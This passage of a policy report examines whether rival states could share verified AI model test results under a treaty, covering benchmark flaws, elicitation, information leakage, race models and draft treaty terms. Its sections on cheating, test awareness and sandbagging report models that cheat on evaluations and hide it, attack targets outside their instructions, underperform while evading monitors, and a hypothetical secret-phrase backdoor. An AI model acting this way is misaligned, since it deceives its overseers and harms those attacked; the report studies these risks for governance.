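METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a treaty set a limit of 60 hours, A could report a pass under METR's usual rule, even allowing for the margin of error, and a fail under either of the other two rules. All three results would come from the same runs, and an enclave could sign any of them. The two states would therefore have to agree before the test on how to count cheating.

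They would also need a way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in its hacking tests and found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts and use an AI monitor, which may miss some cases.

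This is a problem for sealed tests, in which nobody sees what M wrote. M has few ways to cheat on T, because a program compares its short answers with a key. But if a test required M to write software or break into a simulated network, the states would have to trust a monitor inside the enclave to detect cheating, or let someone read transcripts full of dangerous material.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared confidentially. OpenAI also reviewed the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. METR warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A rival state would have even less reason to accept a judgment that relies on the developer's confidential information.

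### Tests with mistakes in them

A test can also score answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. Hidden checks determine whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others tested for features that the problem didn't request. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

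OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Some checks were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The highest score in the audit report was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. Even if the model solved all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones.

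Errors on this scale could reverse the result of T. M scored 164 out of 400, or 41%, which is below the limit of 50%. Suppose the marking key is wrong for 120 questions, so M gets no credit for answering them correctly. M's 164 marks then all come from the other 280 questions, giving a score of 59%, which is above the limit. If the key instead accepts wrong answers, M's true score is below 41%.

B has some protection because the two states set the limit at the average score of science graduates. If the graduates took the same faulty test and lost as many marks as M, the comparison would still be fair. It would be unfair if the errors affected people and models differently, for example because M had learned the errors from the same textbook as the person who wrote the key.

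### What the testers switched off

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, show how much a result depends on its conditions. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking, and gave it security work in a simulation to see whether it stayed within its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the job in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to define the scope more clearly, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside it.

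In December, AISI published a test of how well the model could hack when instructed to. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Some test conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had again disabled the safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Other conditions made it harder. The models had no human help, and they might have done better with larger budgets or better software tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's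 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that its results are a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

AISI stresses that these test conditions do not reflect how developers release their models to the public, so the 29.2% is not the chance that a customer's copy of GPT-6 Astra will attack someone. But A's armed forces, or a thief who stole the weights, could run the model without its filters, so B would need results both with and without the filters.

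Zero Energy measured an ability, while the simulation measured a tendency to exceed instructions. T measures only an ability, so even a perfect result would give B no information about whether M obeys its operators.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI said the main limitation of its simulation was that GPT-6 Astra might have noticed that the targets were not real and behaved differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, also treats such awareness as a limitation of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

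A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this and evade detection, the model was able to underperform without the monitors noticing. This shows that the model can sandbag when pushed to, but not that it does so on its own initiative.

B's more immediate worry is that A itself could train M to answer questions about pathogens badly unless the user enters a secret phrase. A would then submit the same weights it uses every day, the fingerprints would match, and M would pass the test.

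B's defence is elicitation, but B is at a disadvantage as an outside assessor because its specialists have two weeks with M, while A's engineers have worked with it for months. The sample declaration lets B's program retrain a copy of M, which may recover an ability that M has but did not show in testing. However, if the retrained copy does much better, B cannot easily tell whether M already had the ability or the training added it.

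Giving a model too little computing power can also hide what it can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens that models could use on each hacking task. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. More computing power helped less where a model could not check its own work, and it soon stopped helping on a set of medical questions. It might soon stop helping on T too, but B should confirm that M's score has stopped rising before treating it as M's best.

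Testing at a sealed site also limits what the result can show. AISI often gives models internet access because a real attacker would have it. A neutral data centre with no outside connection cannot provide that access, and an offline library only partly replaces it.

Better behaviour in tests would not necessarily be reassuring. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. It argues that a test before release cannot resolve this, because the assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A would be very unlikely to give B that access.

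### Why a pass proves less than a fail

A model fails a test of dangerous hacking ability by scoring too high. Breaking into a well-defended test network shows that the model can do it, but a model that doesn't break in may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens, received poor instructions, or deliberately underperformed.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. But AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to that equipment. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

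An invented calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose that B thinks there is a 20% chance that M is dangerous. The test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 2% of harmless ones. If M fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 88%.

If M passes, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 9%.

If elicitation were good enough to catch 95% of dangerous models, a pass would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. B's confidence in a pass therefore depends mainly on how hard the testers tried.

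The rule has exceptions. A model may fail because it cheated or memorised the answers. In a basic test, such as the test of laboratory skills that McCaslin and colleagues describe, a low score can also be stronger evidence than a high one. T is partly this kind of test, because someone who can answer questions about a weapon may still be unable to build one. But a low score is strong evidence only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could.

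Tests of behaviour can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that 300 test runs show no misbehaviour is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave about 10,000 times a day.

### When two states use different tests

A single organisation's scores can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI advises readers not to compare most of the safety scores in its latest report with those in earlier ones, because it has since changed the questions, graders and policies behind them. Scores from two rival governments would be harder still to compare, because their tests would have much less in common.

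Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on the test. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest network in every run it completed. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gave it challenges against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none in the top category, "Elite". If one state defined a dangerous hacking model as one that can solve AISI's hardest network, and another as one that can solve Irregular's Elite challenges, they would classify GPT-6 Astra differently.

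Differences in budget, number of attempts or treatment of cheating could have a similar effect. So could differences in language, as the joint tests by the network of AI institutes showed. If A tests M in English with one attempt per question, while B tests its own model in Chinese with ten attempts, they are making different claims even if both report "below 50%".

Each side may also suspect the other of choosing a test that suits it. CAISI, the American institute, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did much worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI had written itself. Neither model could have seen that benchmark in training, which is a good reason to use it. But Beijing could object that the result favoured an American model and came from a test that Americans wrote, ran and reported.

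The two states could avoid some of these disputes by running both sides' tests on both sides' models, with the same budgets. They could also test an open-weights model that either can download. If A reported that M scored below that model on T, B would have a reference point it could examine, although gaps of the same size on different tests might not mean the same thing.

### Shared methods and secret questions

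Allied governments have begun to write common testing standards. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives members a shared guide to best practice, including how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable tests. AISI recorded that at an earlier meeting in San Diego, members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be and had not settled how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, as opposed to a model alone. China is not a member, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a treaty, do not share even these basic standards.

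If the states agreed on the questions as well as the method, they would have to keep the questions secret, because models can learn public questions in training. The coding test SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much of it three other models had memorized. Each could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording for at least some problems. Another model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by information it had learned in training.

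Such leaks raise the score on a programming test, but A could use leaks from T to train M to give wrong answers. If a test measures behaviour, such as whether M refuses to help with an attack, A could train M to behave well only on the known examples.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can find the mistakes. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find flaws in problems that anyone could read, whereas A cannot check T. B could partly solve this by retiring some questions each year and letting both states audit them. If 30% of the retired questions were faulty, the states would know to distrust the earlier results.

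New questions also make it harder for A to prepare. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a hacking test that OpenAI built from security flaws found in the previous three months, so that models could not have studied them. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 39%, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But scores from a test that keeps changing are hard to compare over time. B could repeat some old questions in every edition, as exam boards do, as long as the enclave has kept them secret.

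The states would have to replace the test eventually anyway. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

### What imperfect results are good for

Supporters of sharing can accept these problems and still argue that B benefits from the results. A flawed test can reveal a trend if the same assessor uses it the same way each time. AISI reported that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. It also found that open-weights models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. If T's mistakes stay the same, B can be fairly sure that a rise from 22% for M's predecessor to 41% for M is real, although neither figure is exact.

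Test results show the direction of a trend more reliably than its speed. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the measured rate of improvement in hacking ability over the past year rose by about 60%. B would need to know the budget before using such results to predict when A's next model would cross the limit. It would also need a score or a score range, not just a pass.

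An inconclusive result can also be useful if it prompts a closer look. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of hacking ability. Further investigation showed that the model could find and combine previously unknown flaws in well-protected software, and OpenAI then concluded that it was at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

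Such results are much less useful for granting permission, because a mistaken or forged pass could lead B to relax its precautions. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting a fail or a score close to the limit trigger more testing. A pass would mean only that routine checks continued. OpenAI could investigate for as long as it liked because it owned the model, but B would need a right to a longer second test. A would have to grant that right before either state knew M's score.

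## What would the shared results give away, and could they speed up a race?

Cryptography can hide the weights of state A's model M during a test, but not the result, which the treaty requires A to share with state B. B then learns something about A's strength as well as its compliance. Researchers disagree about whether this knowledge would calm two rivals or make them race harder. Their evidence comes from formal models and older weapons programmes, since no rivals are known to have exchanged such results.

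### Eighty bits

Suppose the treaty requires 20 pass-or-fail tests at each of four checkpoints in M's training run. B receives at most one bit per test, or 80 bits in total. M's trillion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is 200 billion times as much, so B could never rebuild M from the results.

Eighty bits is a maximum, because B learns little from an outcome it expected. If B was already 90% sure that M would pass a test, the result gives it on average only

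−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

But the number of bits is a poor guide to their value. Suppose one test measures whether M can break into a well-defended network without help. If M exceeds the limit, B learns from a single bit that A has a new weapon. If M stays far below every limit, B may conclude that A has fallen behind and take a harder line in a dispute.

### How small leaks add up

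M correctly answered 164 of the 400 questions on the biological-weapons test, T, but B knows only from the "pass" that M's score was no higher than 180. If B could repeat T with limits of its own choosing, it could first check whether M scored above 200, and then halve the remaining range with each run. Nine runs would reveal the exact score, because there are 401 possible scores and nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

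B could also misuse the secrecy of its questions, which A could not read. It might fill an entire test with variations on one question about A's training methods. If M had learned the answer from its developer's internal documents, B would learn one of A's secrets from the verdict.

If the states agreed on a fixed list of tests and limits before training, B could not adapt its questions to earlier answers. The treaty could also limit repeat tests and let a small panel that both states trust confirm that the questions are about biological weapons. If B has a right to a longer second test when M scores close to the limit, the states should fix that test in advance too.

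Reporting results in bands reduces what B learns from each one. An exact score on T can carry up to 8.6 bits of information, while one of ten equally wide bands can carry up to 3.3. A could also hold back its checkpoint results until the end of the run, so that B could not follow its progress month by month, but B would lose the early warning that makes checkpoint tests useful. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a report arrives only after A has trained and copied a model, B gets information but no warning.

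Daley also warns that a rival can combine small disclosures. The dates of A's declarations may show how often its developer starts a new experiment. B could compare those dates with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements, research papers and chip deliveries. B could also store everything and analyse it again with better AI in five years, so A has to consider what B might infer by then.

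Daley would address this with a requirement he calls filterability. The equipment should separate the compliance claim from all other information, and A should be able to check what B collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information leaks when B asks many questions and combines the answers with other sources. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven whether these methods would work against a state.

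### Why monitoring can prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control agreements usually fail because monitoring close enough to show that a state is complying also exposes that state to attack.

In their model, A can arm in secret, and B offers it a reward for holding back. Let τ be the chance that B notices a secret programme in a given period, λ the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and *k* its cost. *G* is what A would gain from success, and *S* is the largest reward that B could withdraw. Leaving out a small discount for delay, A has no reason to cheat if

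[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is what A can expect to lose, because B withdraws the reward if it notices the programme or if the finished weapon becomes known. The right side is what A can expect to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, *k* = 2, *G* = 100 and *S* = 20, B needs at least a one-in-three chance of noticing the programme. If success were worth 200 to A, B would need at least an 89% chance.

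Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Closer monitoring may show B where A's forces are or how weak they are, and at some point B would gain more from using this knowledge than from keeping the deal. If that point is 60%, the two states can settle on any level between 33% and 60% when success is worth 100. When success is worth 200, no level satisfies both requirements, so there is no deal.

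Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers' most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which their spies could count.

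Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very large arms races, but not that those races would have ended without it.

### Do sealed tests escape the trade-off?

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring has no effect on the military balance, a deal is always possible, however tempted A is to cheat. This is encouraging for AI, because a check that revealed only whether A was complying would remove the obstacle to a deal.

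Weapons inspectors have come close to this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 distinguished between types of missile by measuring neutrons. It also argues that AI has no comparable measurement, because there is not yet a generally accepted method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance.

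Even a perfectly sealed test solves only part of the problem. A missile inspector could confirm a missile's type without learning how well it worked. But the treaty limits M's ability, which is part of A's strength, so B cannot check that limit without learning something about A's strength.

Checking that A has left nothing out exposes more. Daley notes that B could learn from chip inventories and network traffic how fast A can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. AI is a mixed case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Private companies own the sites for most leading models, which makes monitoring safer, and large data centres are hard to hide. But monitoring is riskier where permitted and forbidden work look alike and happen in the same place.

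A also has to believe that the seal will hold. For the most sensitive computations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects this to take a few years of intense work on data-centre security and verification equipment (*Verification for International AI Governance*).

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool for checking compliance can also be used for espionage, so improving it does not always make agreement easier. Daley describes a loop in which one state restricts its data for fear of spying, the other becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first becomes more afraid. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

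A's fear would have some basis. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* on a speech by Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing. Chu valued AI safety talks for the "visibility into where China is going". Without the talks, she said, Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She no longer speaks for the government, but Chinese officials could see her remarks as a reason to disclose less.

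### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Even if B never used the results to attack A, it might respond by taking more risks with its own models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

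A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ:

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

At full enmity, a lead of 0.9 lets the leader choose a safety level of 90%. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 30%, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake.

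When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and only weak ones gamble. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When the range of capability is wide, two weak teams are a rarer combination than two closely matched ones. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Range of capability, μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
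|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The range is measured relative to the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions. At full enmity, sharing capabilities never lowers the risk compared with the private case, and it raises the risk when the range is wide. In the last row, with half the enmity and a narrower range, sharing lowers the risk. The risk is lowest in every row when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but a treaty cannot restore that ignorance because developers already know roughly how good their own models are.

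### What luck changes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added to the model for two states. A state that is ahead by a margin *d*, after subtracting what it gave up for safety, wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*)).

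The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *d* is 0.2, the leading state wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. States are therefore more tempted to cut precautions in a decisive race, since doing so barely improves their odds when the outcome depends on luck.

In this model, publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut back on safety to win if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, the second effect outweighs the first only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private, because closely matched states quickly become more careful once a small lead no longer decides the race.

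Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each effect. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own programme.

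The missile case supports openness less than it first appears to. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate their model, which is a much easier test than predicting a new case.

If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, each state has less reason to be careful, because it bears the burden of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit. At full enmity, with no information and both states' precautions counting equally, each may choose only half as much safety as when only the winner's precautions count. AI resembles this case because A and B can both run dangerous models.

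A wide gap may not reduce the risk either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology until it catches up, but only if the rivals are moderately hostile at most or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related finding that a wider gap increases the risk between very hostile rivals.

Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. They expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable, as in much of recent AI development. But if rivals can copy a new model's abilities within months, a small lead may not bring a lasting advantage.

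### Safety results are not all capability results

In these scenarios, states learn about each other's capabilities but not their precautions. A treaty could reveal either, and the race models' warnings apply mainly to results that show which state is ahead.

| What B learns about M | What it shows about the race | Likely effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards withstood an agreed attack | Almost nothing | Reassurance |
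| It is below the limit on T | A little about its general ability | Mostly reassurance |
| It can break into well-defended networks | A has a new offensive ability | Alarm, especially if B is close behind |
| It can do much of its developer's research | How fast A may improve | Strong pressure to speed up |

This ranking is a judgement that no experiment has tested. But it suggests that the treaty should start with test results on biological weapons and safeguards, and be more careful with those on hacking and automated research, even though B may want them most.

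If the limit is far above what either state's models can do, both will pass, and neither will learn how close they are. A band just below the limit gives B a better warning, but it can also show B that the two states are nearly level, which is the most dangerous thing to learn in theoretical models of a race.

Verified evidence of precautions could even help the states agree not to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team cuts safety because it expects its rival to do the same, and they suggest that better coordination could allow agreements to move away from this outcome. Such an agreement would be more credible if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

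### The case for sharing

States that lack information about a rival may assume the worst. The United States pursued the atomic bomb partly because it could not tell how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. A verified report that A's models were below a limit might keep B from starting a crash programme against a threat that did not exist.

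A and B would also know a good deal about each other without a treaty, because they can test each other's public models, read research papers and spy. A treaty would mostly add information about unreleased models, where guesses can be furthest from the truth. Because B could check the results, A could not frighten it with empty boasts, as Soviet leaders did with their missiles.

Daley considers such an exchange of warnings plausible if neither state expects a small lead to last and both want to avoid damaging surprises. But if a lead could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to take part. Trump's view that the United States was at least a year ahead, and his reluctance to open up its models, fit this prediction.

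A leader might still accept a trade. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can sometimes gain enough to keep the pact without outside enforcement. An AI version might give B access to useful medical models in exchange for verified limits on B's largest training runs. But the leader would have to choose discoveries that did not help B catch up.

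### Which safety work can rivals share?

A and B would also reveal things while building and agreeing on the tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of joint work. It might advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged four areas of research by these dangers:

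| Area | Main difficulty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of verifying claims | Details of hardware may leak; a partner may plant a hidden flaw | Less challenging |
| Shared procedures and standards | States may bend them to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Shared computers and software | A partner may misuse or sabotage them | More challenging |
| Methods of testing models | Some methods also make models more capable | More challenging |

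Verification is easier to share because much of it concerns facts a developer already knows. For example, a method for proving how many operations M's training took does not improve M. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools publicly, with large rewards for anyone who finds a hidden flaw. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

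Test methods are more sensitive because they can reveal ways to elicit better performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. If B's specialists spent two weeks on M and found a similar trick, A would learn it too.

Their judgements rest on argument rather than measurements, and they do not advise rivals to avoid the harder areas. The division is awkward for a treaty because A and B could design the sealed machine together with relatively little risk, but the tests they most need to run in it are among the hardest to share.

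Two rival states could practise on safer subjects first, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements. The results would do little to limit dangerous models, but the states would learn how to agree on a test, run it and settle a dispute about the score.

### Dangerous questions and commercial secrets

A test of dangerous knowledge can help anyone who wants a model to have that knowledge, because a developer can train a model, score it, change the training and score it again. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical test could guide such work even if its designers meant only to detect the danger. B's test program should therefore run only in the sealed machine, and A should not be able to use it for practice.

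Tests in other fields could expose other secrets. To find out whether M could attack B's power grid, B's experts would need a realistic copy of the grid, and a leak would show A where the real one was weak. A bad result can also be dangerous in itself, because a thief who learned that M had far exceeded the limit on T would know which weights to steal. B should probably not share such a result with every treaty member.

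Companies have different worries. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to hide from an evaluator besides the weights, code and data, including the model's architecture and methods for using extra computing power to improve its answers. Even a model's version number can reveal something, but a developer could replace it with a random label.

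Facts that are harmless separately can reveal some commercial secrets when combined. By one estimate that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne cite, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose B knows that M took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that B's own model needed 6 × 10²⁶ to reach the same score. B could infer that A's methods were roughly eight months ahead, without seeing any of A's code. B could not make this calculation if the treaty required A to report only that the run was above the reporting threshold and that M passed T.

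### Models that anyone can test

What a state gives away also depends on how its companies release their models. If A's developer publishes M's weights, B can run T on its own computers without a treaty or A's permission, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek's models.

The duty would therefore reveal more about a state whose best models are closed. Suppose all of state A's leading models are closed and all of state B's are open. A can already test B's models, so it would learn little from B's declarations, while B would learn about models it could not otherwise examine. A might reasonably consider this a bad bargain. The exchange would be fairer if it covered models that either state's developers use internally or have not yet released, since a company that publishes some weights may keep its best model to itself.

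Open models are easier to test, but it is harder to make promises about them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which ten harmful training examples undermined a model's safeguards at a cost of less than $0.20. The method worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could retrain. The developer of a closed model can stop allowing retraining, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

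For an open model, a claim that "filter F is on" would be of little use to B, because any user could remove the filter. The score with safeguards off would matter more, and B would need it before the release. A could not promise to report every later change, since strangers would make most of them. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of earlier ones. A treaty could require A to declare the version its developer published, but it could not hold A responsible for every copy.

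## How would the duty be written, run and enforced?

Even if two states can prove their claims about an AI model and want to exchange the results, they need a legal text that specifies who reports what, to whom and by when, and what happens when a check fails. No government is known to have published such a text. The existing drafts come from researchers, and the most detailed would halt advanced AI development rather than let it continue under rules.

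### What the published drafts require

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI until someone can show how to do it safely. The agreement's 15 articles would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². M's 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would be 310 times the ban's threshold.

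Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would oversee a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). States must "report any training run above the Monitored Threshold to the CTB, prior to initiation", and any site with more than 16 H100-class chips must accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage". The CTB "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC".

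One article comes close to a duty to share test results. It lets the secretariat test declared models and give member states a summary, but "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. B therefore has to trust the secretariat's officials. To turn the article into the duty, drafters would have to require the summary and add evidence that B could check, such as a signed verdict from a secure enclave.

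Other articles conflict with that promise. A must give the secretariat copies of a monitored model on request, including the finished version, and the secretariat must pass everything it receives to both powers. Read literally, these articles could require the secretariat to give A's weights to B. A real treaty would have to explicitly exempt weights, code and data from the sharing clause.

An earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also aims to prevent the early creation of human-level AI. Its preamble supports research into "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance" with rules on AI hardware.

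A halt needs stricter terms than a reporting duty because a single forbidden model could defeat its purpose. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research and requires monitoring of chip factories. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a system for continued development, where countries agree on minimum safety standards and an international body checks that each country enforces them.

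### Who must report, and when?

A treaty that covered only companies would be easier to negotiate but would leave a large gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security. Governments often don't publish their rules for those fields, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. If the treaty copied the exemption, A could transfer M to its army and stop reporting.

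Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, nevertheless leave out military and intelligence systems, which they expect to need separate rules. The longer proposal argues that private companies build most leading models, that military agreements will take longer, and that civilian rules can serve as a trial for military ones. The MIRI draft covers every large group of chips but allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. As a compromise, the duty could apply to a model regardless of who uses it, so that M would stay under the treaty after the army adopted it.

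The simplest trigger for a report is the size of the training run, but the treaty has to define how to count its operations. Developers can make each operation faster by using less precise numbers. The MIRI draft counts the total operations or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the reported size of a run by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The threshold would also become outdated as training methods improve. The draft cites a threefold saving in computation each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to cover equally capable models. A treaty therefore needs other triggers, such as a test score close to the limit, a change to M's weights or tools, or a serious incident.

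Reports on chips can be due on a fixed schedule. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to list their large groups of chips, and requires an update at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Reports on models should instead be due when training starts, when M is first used and whenever M is later changed. A reporting duty would give B notice of these events but no power to block them. The MIRI draft goes further and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before a monitored run can start.

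### The law at home

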